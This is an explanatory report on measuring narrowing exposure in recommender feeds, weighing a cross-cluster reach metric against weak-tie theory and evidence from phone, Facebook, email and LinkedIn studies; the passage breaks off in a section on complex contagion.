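# Can weak-tie theory supply a measure of narrowing exposure in recommender feeds?

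## What would a measure of narrowing have to show that engagement does not?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the content or accounts shown to each user. Recommender systems assemble the main feeds of Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok, and suggest films on Netflix and podcasts on Spotify. They exist because people have access to far more material than they have time to look at. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) reports in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that by 2016, shortly before Instagram began to rank its feed, users were missing 70 per cent of the posts in it.

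Companies tune and judge recommender systems largely by engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Critics have long worried about narrowing, a fall over time in the range of content people are exposed to. To track narrowing, a platform or regulator would need a suitable outcome metric, meaning a number that describes what a system does to its users and that people can use to judge or steer the system.

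### How a feed is made

The large platforms build their feeds in much the same way. In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Edelson and colleagues describe a pipeline that selects candidate posts, ranks them and assembles the feed.

Candidate posts are either connected, meaning they come from accounts the user has befriended or follows, or unconnected, meaning they come from any other account. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes how Facebook handles connected posts, and its *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a separate system for unconnected ones. X ranks both kinds together. Because the pool is too large to examine closely, Facebook uses a lightweight model to cut the connected posts to about 500.

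Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on every remaining post. X's description, published with its code in May 2026, lists fifteen such actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post and blocking its author. Meta says Facebook's feed uses over 100 prediction models. Narayanan writes that nearly all major systems base these estimates on how similar users engaged with similar posts in the past.

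The system then turns these estimates into one score. X uses a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, and blocks and reports have negative ones, so a post that the user would probably report ranks lower. The posts with the highest scores go to the top, with some adjustments. X lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly. Facebook breaks up runs of similar posts, then mixes in recommended posts and advertisements. Each item that is finally shown to the user is an exposure, whether or not the user acts on it.

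Most exposures draw no click, like or comment. Narayanan puts the engagement rate for recommended posts below 1 per cent on most platforms and a little over 5 per cent on TikTok. Platforms still rely on engagement because they can observe a click or a swipe immediately. A company may want satisfied users who come back for years, but it has no good way to connect that aim with the choice of one post for one person at one moment. The companies know that engagement is a stand-in for that aim, and Meta also surveys users on whether a post was worth their time and uses the answers in its predictions.

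### Three forms of narrowing

A system that learns from past clicks can influence the clicks it learns from next. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, give the example of a user who watches several anime clips. The system infers a taste for anime, recommends more of it and collects more anime clicks. Over several rounds, travel and science gradually drop out of the feed. This is diet narrowing, in which one person sees fewer kinds of content or sources.

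Sorting happens when different groups of users come to see different content. Suppose the nurses and farmers in one town used to see much the same local posts. A year later, the nurses' feeds are full of posts about a dispute at the hospital, and the farmers' feeds are full of posts about a dispute over water. Each feed may cover as many subjects as before, but the two groups' feeds no longer overlap.

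Convergence happens when everyone comes to see the same few things. For example, pupils who used to bring different songs and jokes to school have now all watched the same five clips.

Each user can consume a wider range of items while the platform's users as a whole consume a narrower one. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, imagine a platform with four users and four items, where each user consumes a different item. A recommender then moves all four users to items A and B. Each user now consumes two items instead of one, but no one consumes C or D.

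Their field experiment on Spotify produced nearly the opposite pattern. In spring 2019, Spotify showed a shelf of ten podcasts to about 853,000 premium subscribers who had never played a podcast there. Some subscribers got picks based on their music listening, and the others got the podcasts most popular among people of their own age group, gender and country. The personal picks raised podcast streams by 28.90 per cent. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the diversity of each listener's categories was 11.51 per cent lower with personal picks, while diversity across listeners was 5.96 per cent higher, meaning that listeners had less in common. The experiment measured what people played, not what Spotify showed them, and the 11.51 per cent is not a causal estimate, because the personal picks also changed which subscribers streamed podcasts at all.

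Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, distinguish between how much users differ in their average consumption and how varied each user's own consumption is. In their simulations, recommenders that learned from past consumption drew all users towards the same blockbusters but left the variety of each user's consumption roughly unchanged.

### What "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" run together

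Public debate mostly uses two other terms. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced "echo chamber" in a 2001 book, and the activist Eli Pariser made "filter bubble" the title of a book ten years later. Bruns (2019) points out in *Filter bubble* that neither man defined his term clearly, and many writers now treat the two as synonyms. In Pariser's opening anecdote, two friends search for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill, and one gets investment information while the other gets news. This difference between two people at one moment is closer to sorting, yet "filter bubble" commonly refers to one person's narrowing exposure.

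Later definitions still differ. Michiels and colleagues, quoted in *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025), define a filter bubble as a decrease over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations. That is diet narrowing, provided the recommendations are displayed. Anwar and colleagues divide the difference between users by the variety within each user's diet, so their figure falls both when diets widen and when users become more alike. Bruns defines an echo chamber as a group whose members prefer to connect with one another, and a filter bubble as a group whose members prefer to communicate with one another. Neither of his definitions refers to what a feed displays. The Reuters Institute's *The truth behind filter bubbles* attributes echo chambers to too much of what we like and filter bubbles to the automatic removal of what we dislike.

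Whether a study finds echo chambers depends partly on how it defines and measures them. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, sorted 129 studies into 76 that supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 with mixed results and 26 with little or no support. Studies that looked for links between like-minded people often found echo chambers, while studies of the content people see across their wider media use, many of them surveys, tended not to. Both groups may well be right, since a person can retweet only people they agree with and still read widely.

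### Two posts with the same numbers

A cluster here is a set of users who are more densely linked to each other than to the users around them, or who behave more like each other than like those users. Two posts could each have 1,000 exposures and 50 clicks, with almost all of the first post's exposures inside one cluster and the second's spread over four. An engagement report would give both posts identical figures, because it counts actions regardless of who took them.

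Engagement could rise, fall or stay level under any form of narrowing, so a change in engagement does not show whether exposure is narrowing. The anime viewer may click more as the feed narrows. If the nurses and the farmers keep clicking at their old rates, each group on its own dispute, the town's total stays the same. Pupils who replay five clips can produce as much viewing time as pupils who watch fifty.

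Clicks can still misrepresent what a feed shows people, even when they are broken down by person and subject. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited six months of logs from a mobile news app and found that the articles people clicked on were less varied in category than the articles recommended to them. Judging the app by its clicks would therefore have made its recommendations look narrower than they were. Part of the gap arises because a person who clicks three times can cover only a few categories, and the gap shrank when Park compared equal numbers of recommendations and clicks. Even so, among users with enough data on both, clicks were more concentrated than recommendations, by 0.082 on an index that reaches 1 when everything falls into a single category.

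Controlled trials can also miss harms to society as a whole. Platforms usually test a change by giving it to a random set of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Narayanan objects that this assumes each user behaves independently, whereas such a harm reaches users in both groups, and people who never open the app. Asking users what they like would not be enough either. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets an engagement-based algorithm picked for them, but also that ranking by their stated preferences might reinforce echo chambers.

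This report examines a proposal to measure cross-cluster reach, which is how widely an item's exposures spread over clusters compared with a stated baseline. The two posts do differ in this reach. The proposal borrows from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who argued in 1973 that weak ties, such as those between acquaintances, carry information between groups.

### Five tests for an outcome metric

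Whether cross-cluster reach or any rival deserves a place beside engagement depends on five tests.

1. The metric must track narrowing and not something else. Variety of clicks does badly here, since it depends on how often people click. Anwar and colleagues' ratio has a different weakness, because convergence can make it look better. Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023), in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*, separate the range of items each user sees from the range of users each item reaches. Cross-cluster reach describes the audiences of items, so any link between it and a person's diet needs evidence.

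2. It must move when narrowing occurs. Narrowing is a fall, which means that a single reading tells an observer little without an earlier reading or a comparison group. A metric can also respond to one form and miss another: in the four-user example from Holtz and colleagues, a measure of individual variety goes up while the platform's four items shrink to two. Choosing the point of comparison is a problem in itself. Bengani and colleagues cite a study of Google News in Germany in which eleven outlets supplied 86 per cent of the articles over six days, and they find no consensus on what such a figure ought to be.

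3. It must separate the ranking system's part from users' own choices. Someone who follows only angling accounts, and reads nothing else, will have a narrow feed of connected content under almost any ranking rule. In the news app that Park studied, about 11 per cent of the clicks open to comparison went to an article on that day's recommendation list, against the 9 per cent or so that a chance baseline predicted. Many clicks came through other parts of the app. Random assignment gives a much cleaner answer, as on Spotify, where the two groups' shelves differed only in the podcasts on them. Without it the two influences are hard to pull apart, and Hartmann and colleagues report that earlier studies have mostly looked at one or the other.

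4. An outsider must be able to compute it. Any measure of exposure needs records of who saw what, and Bengani and colleagues note that people outside a platform often cannot get them. Edelson and colleagues make the comparison with cars: independent agencies can crash-test a vehicle, but nobody outside the major social media companies can collect meaningful data on what their feeds do to people. Published code does not fill this gap. A reader of X's code can learn how a post gets its score, but not which users saw the post.

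5. It must be hard to satisfy without real improvement. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous. Facebook's 2018 metric, "meaningful social interactions", was an attempt to favour friends and family over brands and media. It gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, and content that provoked outrage gained reach. Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 but kept a high weight on comments, which Narayanan suspects rewarded divisive posts in turn. A platform under orders to raise cross-cluster reach could find a shortcut too, for instance by scattering posts among strangers who scroll straight past them.

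## What does weak-tie theory claim, and under what conditions?

The case for cross-cluster reach rests on an argument about friends and acquaintances. In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Granovetter (1973) wanted to explain how dealings between pairs of people add up to patterns across a whole society. He focused on the strength of the tie between two people and worked out what it implies for the spread of news, job hunting and local politics.

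### Strong ties and shared friends

Granovetter defines the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of the relation, how much they confide in each other and the services they do each other. He thought the combination was probably linear, but gave no weights and left measurement to later studies. For his purpose it was enough that readers could roughly agree whether a tie was strong, weak or absent. He classed the tie between neighbours who only nod to each other in the street as absent.

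Granovetter's main hypothesis is that the stronger the tie between two people, the more their other contacts overlap. The overlap is the share of other people tied to at least one of the two who are tied to both.

A small version of the town of nurses and farmers illustrates this. Ann, Beth and Carol are nurses and close friends. Dan, Ed and Frank are farmers and close friends. Ann and Dan are acquaintances who sing in the same choir. Gwen, a pharmacist, is an acquaintance of Carol and of Frank. There are no other ties. Ann and Beth, who have a strong tie, know two other people between them (Carol and Dan), and both know Carol. Ann and Dan, who have a weak tie, know four other people between them (Beth, Carol, Ed and Frank) and have none in common.

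Time together is one reason to expect this pattern. If Ann spends 60 per cent of her time with Beth and 40 per cent with Carol, and these times are independent, all three will be together 24 per cent of the time, so Beth and Carol will get to know each other. Close friends also tend to be alike, so Beth and Carol will probably get on. If they did not, each would feel the strain of disliking a good friend's good friend. These reasons all apply less to acquaintances.

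### Why bridges should be weak

If the hypothesis is right, it should be especially rare for A to have strong ties to both B and C when B and C have no tie to each other. Granovetter called this arrangement the "forbidden triad". He knew that it occurs, but assumed that it never does to see what would follow. His conclusions should therefore hold approximately, to the extent that the triad is rare. As evidence that it is rare, he cited the sociologist James Davis, who had analysed 651 charts of who chose whom in various groups. In 90 per cent of them, trios with two mutual choices and one missing link were rarer than expected by chance. To use this result, Granovetter had to assume that a mutual choice marks a strong tie, which he conceded was not obvious.

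A bridge is a tie that is the only path between two parts of a network. Suppose Gwen moves away, leaving the tie between Ann and Dan as the only path between the nurses and the farmers, and suppose this tie is strong.

1. Ann has another strong tie, to Beth.
2. Because Ann has strong ties to both Beth and Dan, and the forbidden triad never occurs, Beth and Dan must have at least a weak tie.
3. News can therefore go from Ann to Beth to Dan, so the tie between Ann and Dan is not the only path after all.

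A strong tie between Ann and Dan thus cannot be a bridge unless neither of them has any other strong tie, which Granovetter thought unlikely except in a very small group. He therefore concluded that all bridges are weak ties, but many weak ties are not bridges.

In a large network, one tie is rarely the only path between two people. Granovetter therefore added the local bridge, a tie that is the only short path between them. A tie is a local bridge of degree n if the shortest other path between its two ends has n steps, where n is more than 2. With Gwen back in town, Ann can reach Dan without the choir, but only in four steps, through Carol, Gwen and Frank, so their tie is a local bridge of degree 4. The tie between Ann and Beth is not a local bridge, because they can also reach each other in two steps through Carol.

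The same reasoning shows that local bridges must be weak. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Strong and Weak Ties*, restate it as a proof with two explicit assumptions: the person at one end of the tie has at least two strong ties, and is never at the centre of a forbidden triad. They call the second assumption too extreme for any large social network and compare it to ignoring air resistance when calculating a ball's flight. The looser conclusion is that a strong local bridge tends not to last, because the friends on either side meet and create a short cut.

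*The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1983), a review of later research that reuses the 1973 title, reports Noah Friedkin's direct test of whether local bridges are weak ties. Friedkin mapped the contacts among 97 biologists at an American university and found eleven local bridges. All eleven were weak, although weak ties made up only 69 per cent of all ties. If tie strength were unrelated to bridging, this would happen less than 2 per cent of the time.

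### What happens when a tie disappears

Granovetter claimed that removing the average weak tie would reduce the chances of transmission more than removing the average strong one. He proposed testing this by deleting a tie, then counting how many paths break and measuring how much longer the remaining ones become.

The seven-person town is small enough to do this by hand. It has 21 pairs of people, and the shortest paths between them add up to 36 steps. The table shows the effect of deleting each tie in turn.

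| Tie deleted | Strength | Steps between its two ends afterwards | Steps added over all 21 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann–Dan | Weak | 4 | 10 |
| Carol–Gwen | Weak | 4 | 7 |
| Gwen–Frank | Weak | 4 | 7 |
| Ann–Beth or Dan–Ed | Strong | 2 | 3 |
| Ann–Carol or Dan–Frank | Strong | 2 | 3 |
| Beth–Carol or Ed–Frank | Strong | 2 | 2 |

In the example, deleting a weak tie adds 8 steps on average, and deleting a strong one adds fewer than 3. The example is favorable to the claim because every weak tie in it is a local bridge. A weak tie between two nurses with the same friends would lower the weak-tie average.

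Longer paths matter only if news is less likely to travel along them. Granovetter borrowed from Davis the assumption that the chance of something passing from one person to another rises with the number of friendly paths between them and falls with the length of those paths. He added that there was surprisingly little evidence for or against it. But Friedkin, whom Granovetter quotes in his 1983 review, later pointed out that if regular communication depends on many short paths, a local bridge is a possible but unlikely route for news. News may cross it only occasionally, even if that news is new and important to the people on the other side.

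Granovetter gives the example of a rumour. Someone tells it to all their close friends, who tell all of theirs. Because close friends share friends, many people hear it two or three times. If people become a little less eager to repeat it with each retelling, it may die out inside a few tight groups. If people tell acquaintances instead, the rumour reaches more people who have not heard it and is more likely to cross a bridge before it fades.

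This argument depends on the rumour fading. In a footnote, Granovetter concedes that if people never tired of repeating the rumour, everyone would eventually hear it, since few real networks contain groups with no outside ties. Weak ties would then change only how many people hear it in a given time, which he suggests calling the "velocity" of transmission. A measure based on this version of the claim would have to record when people saw a post as well as whether they saw it.

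Granovetter's evidence in 1973 was suggestive but thin. Anatol Rapoport and William Horvath had asked 851 pupils at a Michigan junior high school to rank their eight best friends. They then followed the chains of choices outward from small random samples of pupils. Chains of first and second choices reached the fewest pupils, and chains of seventh and eighth choices reached the most. In another experiment, white participants tried to get a booklet to a Black stranger by passing it through people they knew. Half the chains reached the target when the first Black recipient was the sender's "acquaintance", compared with 26 per cent when the recipient was a "friend".

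Granovetter also interviewed professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who had heard of the job through a contact, 16.7 per cent had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, 27.8 per cent once a year or less, and the rest somewhere in between. A colleague, Donald Light, objected that most of anyone's ties are weak, so most job news would come through weak ties even if strength made no difference. Granovetter could not settle the point because he had no figures on all of people's ties. The same objection applies to a measure of cross-cluster reach, so its definition includes a stated baseline.

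### Position instead of weakness

Weak ties are useful in this theory only because they are more likely to be bridges. In *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital*, the sociologist Ronald Burt focuses on the bridging position itself rather than the strength of the tie. A structural hole is a gap between two groups whose members attend to their own activities and not to each other's. Someone with contacts on both sides hears different news from each, hears it early and can decide what to pass on.

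Burt compares two imaginary people, Robert and James, who each have six strong ties and one weak one. James's contacts all belong to one group, while Robert's belong to three, so Robert hears more new information. Robert's ties to the two outside groups are strong, and one of them is a bridge in the strict sense. Granovetter's simplified argument rules out strong ties that are bridges, but for Burt the strength of a bridge does not matter. Borgatti and Halgin (2011) write in *On Network Theory* that Granovetter prefers the more distant cause, the strength of the tie, while Burt prefers the nearer one, the bridging.

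Burt also supplies a number, which he calls network constraint. It measures how far a person's relations lead back to the same few contacts:

constraint of person i = 100 × Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ + Σ_q pᵢ_q p_qⱼ)²

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of person i's relations that goes to contact j, and the inner sum adds the share that leads to j indirectly, through other contacts q. If all ties in the town count equally, Beth, who knows only Ann and Carol, scores 89, and Ann, who knows Beth, Carol and Dan, scores 56. A lower score means fewer overlapping sources. The index measures a person's position among their contacts, not what news reached them.

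If position matters rather than tie strength, a route between clusters need not be an acquaintance. Burt's version is therefore easier to apply to a recommender system, though it removes the link to weak ties that gave the theory its name.

### What the ties must be like

Granovetter assumed that all ties are positive and symmetric, meaning that the two people are on friendly terms and the tie runs both ways. He said a full theory might also have to cover hostile and one-sided ties. For example, someone who follows a politician on X to mock her has a tie that is neither friendly nor mutual.

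A weak tie may not bring new information, even if it is friendly and mutual. In the 1983 review, Granovetter stresses that only weak ties that act as bridges have the effects he described, and that most weak ties may not be bridges. His argument requires only that weak ties act as bridges more often than their numbers alone would predict. He uses the distinction between bridging and other weak ties to interpret a survey of Philadelphia adults by Ericksen and Yancey, in which finding a job through a weak tie was associated with higher income among well-educated people and lower income among the poorly educated. He suggests that poorer people's acquaintances are often friends of their friends or relatives, and hear of the same jobs.

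Granovetter's best-known case concerns where bridging ties come from. In the 1950s Boston planned to demolish the West End, a working-class district with a large Italian community, and the residents did not even form an organisation to resist. This puzzled Granovetter, because the sociologist Herbert Gans, who had lived there, described a close-knit social life. He suggested that the residents were close-knit in small groups with few ties between them. West Enders must have had acquaintances, but they met them mainly through friends and relatives, and a tie formed through a mutual friend cannot be a bridge. Few residents belonged to organisations or worked in the district. Charlestown, another working-class part of Boston, had many organisations and most of its men worked locally, and it defeated its renewal plan. Granovetter inferred that a community needs several separate settings where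 people can meet in order to have many bridging ties.

Granovetter had no network data for the West End or Charlestown and called his account speculation. Gans rejected it. *Weak Ties* (Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, 2020) traces the dispute and the planning history behind it. Gans had described people who belonged to more than one group and others who carried news between groups. He attributed the West End's defeat to politics and timing, because nobody in Boston had yet beaten a renewal plan and the neighbourhood's main institutions supported this one. Charlestown fought its plan years later, with the West End as a warning. Granovetter replied that political and network factors affect each other, and that the West End's network would probably have prevented organised resistance anyway. The case illustrates how having several meeting places might matter, but it is poor evidence that they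 decided the outcome.

Gans also raised an objection that applies to any measure based on clusters. West Enders cared about their own street and certain people, and did not think of the West End as a neighbourhood until the city planned to tear it down. The planners had drawn the boundary within which Granovetter then found fragmentation. Drawing the boundary elsewhere may produce different numbers of groups and bridges.

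### Leaflets, newspapers and long chains

A recommended post from a stranger is more like a leaflet than a tip from an acquaintance, so Granovetter's argument about mass media is relevant to feeds. He imagined a community made up entirely of cliques, where people know everyone in their own clique and nobody outside it. Leaflets and radio announcements could tell everyone about a new organisation, but he expected few to join, because earlier studies had found that people rarely act on information from mass media unless it also reaches them through personal ties. People want someone they know to vouch for the organisers. Because no ties connect the cliques, enthusiasm would have to develop separately in each one.

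On this account, reaching a cluster is different from influencing it. Gabriel Weimann's study of an Israeli kibbutz, which Granovetter summarises in 1983, supports the distinction. Weak ties carried news between groups, but strong ties carried most of the influence on people's decisions. A count of exposures across clusters could therefore measure the spread of news without measuring influence on decisions.

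Granovetter's 1973 paper also suggests that mass media may sometimes be a limiting case of long chains of personal contacts, in which many people hear the news but no personal recommendation comes with it. When Granovetter traced job news back to its source, 39.1 per cent of it had come directly from the employer, 45.3 per cent through one intermediary, and only 3.1 per cent through more than two. The few people at the end of these longer chains resembled those who had used agencies and advertisements. Both groups tended to be badly placed in the job market and heard about jobs without having anyone to recommend them. If mass channels do resemble long chains, a channel can reach every cluster and still lack much of what made a short chain of acquaintances valuable.

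The effect of bridging ties also changes over time. In 1983 Granovetter addressed an apparent paradox in research on youth culture, where weak ties seemed to make distant groups more alike. He explained that ideas from another group are new at first, but the groups come to resemble each other as the exchange continues. Ties that protect a group from isolation can therefore eventually leave everyone with the same songs and jokes. He added that network structure only makes this possible, since people still choose which ideas to adopt.

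### How near the theory comes to a metric

In *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, the network scientist Duncan Watts suspects that many people who cite the 1973 paper have not read it carefully. He writes that they might be surprised to find it almost entirely qualitative, with no formulas, a handful of statistics and two figures. Good data were scarce because most studies of how ideas spread had recorded when each person adopted an idea but not who passed it on, and those that asked about contacts usually let people name only a few, which left out acquaintances.

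Granovetter sketched two measures that someone with a full map of ties could calculate, the deletion test and a rough rule for communities. Under that rule, a community is better able to act together the more local bridges it has, perhaps per person, and the higher their degree. Both measures describe the routes that news could take, whereas cross-cluster reach counts where posts actually went. The 1973 paper gives no formula for cross-cluster reach, no rule for drawing the clusters and no baseline.

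## Do weak ties carry new information on real platforms?

Granovetter's figures on job news came from 54 people in one Boston suburb. Phone companies and social platforms now record who contacts whom, how often, and sometimes what people pass on. Researchers have used these records to test his theory on millions of people.

To test whether weak ties carry new information, researchers have to measure tie strength from things a computer can count. Some count contact between two people, such as call minutes, messages or comments. Others count what the two people share, such as mutual contacts or chat groups. If Granovetter was right that close friends have more contacts in common, both measures should rank ties in much the same order.

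### Phone calls

In 2007, Onnela, Saramäki and colleagues published the first test on the scale of a whole society, *Structure and tie strengths in mobile communication networks*. They used 18 weeks of mobile phone records covering about a fifth of one country's population. They counted a tie between two people if each had called the other at least once, and measured its strength by the total length of their calls. The resulting network had 4.6 million people and 7 million ties.

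For each tie they worked out Granovetter's overlap:

overlap of i and j = nᵢⱼ / ((kᵢ − 1) + (kⱼ − 1) − nᵢⱼ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of contacts that i and j share, and kᵢ and kⱼ are their total numbers of contacts. Among the phone users, overlap rose with call time for about 95 per cent of ties, as Granovetter predicted.

Onnela and colleagues also ran a version of his deletion test. The network suddenly fell apart once they had removed 80 per cent of the ties, starting with the weakest. When they started with the strongest, it shrank gradually but never fell apart.

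Weak ties can hold a network together without carrying much news. The phone records did not include what people said, so Onnela and colleagues simulated a piece of news spreading from one person, with the chance of passing it on proportional to the time two people spent on calls. The news spread quickly within a group of friends, then stalled before reaching the next group. Most people first heard it through a tie of intermediate strength, with around 100 seconds of calls in the 18 weeks. People spent little time talking over the weak ties that led to new groups, and their strong ties were mostly within one group.

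The researchers then made every tie equally likely to carry the news. It spread much faster, and most people now heard it through ties with little call time. The value of weak ties for news therefore depends on how much news they carry. A feed can change that by showing an acquaintance's post as readily as a close friend's, even if the two people have not spoken for years.

### Links that Facebook withheld

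Records alone rarely show whether news travelled along a tie, because two close friends who post the same article may have found it separately on a site they both read. Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, addressed this problem with an experiment on Facebook. For seven weeks in 2010, when a user's friend had posted a link, Facebook randomly showed it in that user's feed or withheld it. The experiment covered 253 million users and 76 million links.

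Users shared a link 0.191 per cent of the time when their feed showed it and 0.025 per cent of the time when Facebook withheld it, so seeing it in the feed made sharing about seven times as likely. Users who shared a withheld link had come across it elsewhere.

Bakshy and colleagues measured tie strength by counting four kinds of interaction over the previous three months: private messages, comments on the user's posts, appearances in the same photograph, and comments by both people on the same post. They chose not to count mutual friends, because former classmates may share many friends but no longer talk. So a weak tie in their study need not be a bridge between clusters. A former classmate who shares fifty friends with the user but no longer interacts with them counts as a weak tie, yet belongs to the same cluster as the user's other classmates.

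Users were more likely to share links that close contacts had posted. Among users who saw the link, those who had received three comments from the friend who posted it were 2.83 times as likely to share it as those who had received none. When Facebook withheld the link, the ratio was 3.84, which suggests that close friends often find the same pages independently. According to Bakshy's post for Facebook, *Rethinking Information Diversity in Networks*, seeing a link in the feed made users nearly ten times as likely to share it if it came from a weak tie and six times as likely if it came from a strong one.

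A larger ratio can come with a smaller increase in sharing per link. In an invented example, a rise from 5 to 30 shares per 10,000 views is sixfold and adds 25 shares, while a rise from 1 to 10 is tenfold and adds only 9. On Facebook, a single exposure had more effect when it came from a strong tie.

To compare the two kinds of tie overall, Bakshy and colleagues multiplied the effect of one exposure by the share of exposures that came from ties of that strength:

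contribution of ties of strength k = [p(k, shown) − p(k, withheld)] × f(k)

Here p is the probability that the user shares the link, k is the number of interactions with the friend who posted it, and f(k) is the fraction of all links in users' feeds that came from friends with k interactions. They called a tie weak only if k was 0, so a single comment in three months was enough to make it strong. Even so, weak ties accounted for more of the sharing than all strong ties combined on all four measures.

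Weak ties produced more shares than strong ties because they supplied so many of the links in the feed. Bakshy gives a hypothetical example of someone with 100 weak ties and 10 strong ones, who has a 15 per cent chance of sharing something from each weak tie and a 50 per cent chance from each strong one. This person would be expected to make 15 shares from weak ties and 5 from strong ones. If the feed showed posts from only 30 of the weak ties, they would produce 4.5 shares, fewer than the strong ties, even though the person's friendships and tastes had not changed. Because f(k) depends on what Facebook chose to show, the result reflects the design of the 2010 feed as much as the behaviour of its users.

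Bakshy also concludes that Facebook is not the echo chamber some people expected, because most information there comes from distant contacts, who tend to have different perspectives. But the experiment did not measure perspectives. Bakshy counted a link as new if the user was unlikely to have shared it otherwise, so a new link may still repeat what the user already believes.

### How much each tie carries

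A person may hear from a close colleague ten times a day and from an acquaintance twice a year. Aral and Van Alstyne (2011), in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, argue that this difference in frequency can cancel out the advantage of weak ties. Contacts in separate groups know different things, but the ties to them have less bandwidth, meaning that each carries fewer messages.

They illustrate this with two people who have two contacts each. The first person's contacts are weak ties who know entirely different things. The second person's are strong ties who know exactly the same things but pass on more of them. The table gives the number of new items each person can expect to hear.

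| Conditions | From two weak ties | From two strong ties |
|---|---|---|
| Each contact knows 4 items; a weak tie passes on 2 and a strong tie 3 | 4 | 3.75 |
| A weak tie passes on only 1, and a strong tie passes on all 4 | 2 | 4 |
| As in the first row, but each contact knows 12 items | 4 | 5.25 |
| As in the first row, but all the news changes between one conversation and the next | 4 | 6 |

In the first row, the first strong tie passes on three of the four items, and the second has a three-quarters chance of passing on the fourth. Strong ties provide more new information than weak ones when they carry much more information overall, when there is more to know, or when news goes out of date quickly.

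Aral and Van Alstyne tested the idea on more than 125,000 emails from an American recruiting firm, collected over ten months between 2002 and 2004. They measured how varied the topics of each recruiter's incoming email were, and multiplied this by the number of messages to get the total new information. They measured network diversity with Burt's constraint index. When a recruiter's network diversity rose by one standard deviation, messages per contact fell by 21 per cent on average.

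Total new information rose by 0.35 standard deviations with each one-standard-deviation rise in messages per contact, but by only 0.07 with the same rise in network diversity. However, this measure favours frequent contact, because total new information had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of incoming emails. Variety of topics rose more with network diversity (about 0.15) than with messages per contact (0.085). Narrowing concerns the range of what people see, so the result for variety is more relevant here, and it gives the theory modest support. Aral and Dhillon (2023), in *What (Exactly) Is Novelty in Networks?*, confirmed the trade-off in a company's email network.

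### Jobs on LinkedIn

Granovetter's best-known example of the value of weak ties was finding a job, but large studies of Facebook users seemed to contradict him. They found that people were more likely to follow a strong tie than a weak one into a company. But these studies were correlational, so a trait such as ability or sociability could have influenced both a person's contacts and their career.

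Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022), in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, used experiments that LinkedIn had run on People You May Know, the feature that suggests new connections. The experiments took place in 2015 and 2019 and involved over 20 million members. The researchers measured the strength of a new tie in two ways. One was the number of messages the two members exchanged after connecting. The other was based on the connections they already had in common:

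strength of the tie between i and j = Mᵢⱼ / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ − Mᵢⱼ − 2)

Here Mᵢⱼ is the number of mutual connections, and Dᵢ and Dⱼ are the members' total connection counts. This is the overlap from the phone study, written slightly differently.

LinkedIn randomly assigned members different versions of the feature that suggests connections, because it could not randomly assign the connections themselves. Some versions led members to add more weak ties, and others more strong ties. Suppose that, for every 1,000 members, one version produces 200 more weak ties than another, the number of strong ties stays the same, and two more members find jobs. Because the versions were assigned at random and differed only in the connections they suggested, the extra ties must account for the extra jobs, at a rate of one job per 100 ties. This method, known as instrumental variables, uses only the differences in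 ties that the random versions caused and ignores ties that members would have made anyway.

The results depended on how tie strength was measured. A new tie was more likely to lead to a job as the number of mutual connections rose to about ten, then less likely as it rose further. When strength was measured by messages, the weakest ties were the most useful and the strongest were the least. Simple correlations in the same data had favoured strong ties on both measures, and the experiment reversed that finding.

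Two people with no mutual connections are the most likely to belong to separate clusters, so on Burt's account a tie between them should be especially valuable. On LinkedIn, however, such ties were less useful for finding work than ties between people with a few mutual connections. A measure of reach across clusters that scored ties to the most distant users highest would therefore not favor the ties that helped people most in finding work.

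The evidence on jobs comes only from the 2015 experiments, which had just over 4 million of the 20 million subjects. Almost all of those 4 million were in the United States. The 2019 experiments were too recent to follow people into new jobs, so Rajkumar and colleagues used them to study job applications. Weak ties increased applications overall, especially to industries that make heavy use of software, while strong ties increased applications more in industries that use little software. The researchers did not know what the contacts had said to each other. They counted a job as coming through a tie if a member joined a connection's company at least a year after that connection had worked there and at least a year after the two had linked up.

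### When one contact is not enough

One explanation for the inverted U comes from research on contagion, which here means anything that spreads from person to person. A contagion is simple if one contact is enough to pass it on, as with a virus or easily understood news. It is complex if people adopt it only after several of their contacts have, which is more likely when the behaviour is risky, demanding or unfamiliar. Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in 2007 that long ties between distant groups are poor at spreading complex contagions, and *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (Tschofenig and Guilbeault, 2025) builds on their work.

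The town of nurses and farmers shows the difference. Suppose the three nurses start a boycott, and everyone else will join only when two people they know have joined. Dan knows only one nurse, Ann, and Gwen knows only one, Carol, so the boycott spreads no further. News of it can still reach the farmers, because Ann just has to mention it to Dan.

Now suppose Beth gets to know Dan, and Carol gets to know Ed. Dan knows two nurses and joins. Ed then knows two people who have joined, Carol and Dan, so he joins too, and Frank and Gwen follow. If the farmers had started the boycott, however, it would not have spread, because no nurse knows more than one farmer and Gwen knows only Frank. The boycott can therefore spread from the nurses to the farmers but not back, even though the ties run both ways. Tschofenig and Guilbeault show with proofs and simulations that such one-way routes become more common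 as people need encouragement from more contacts.

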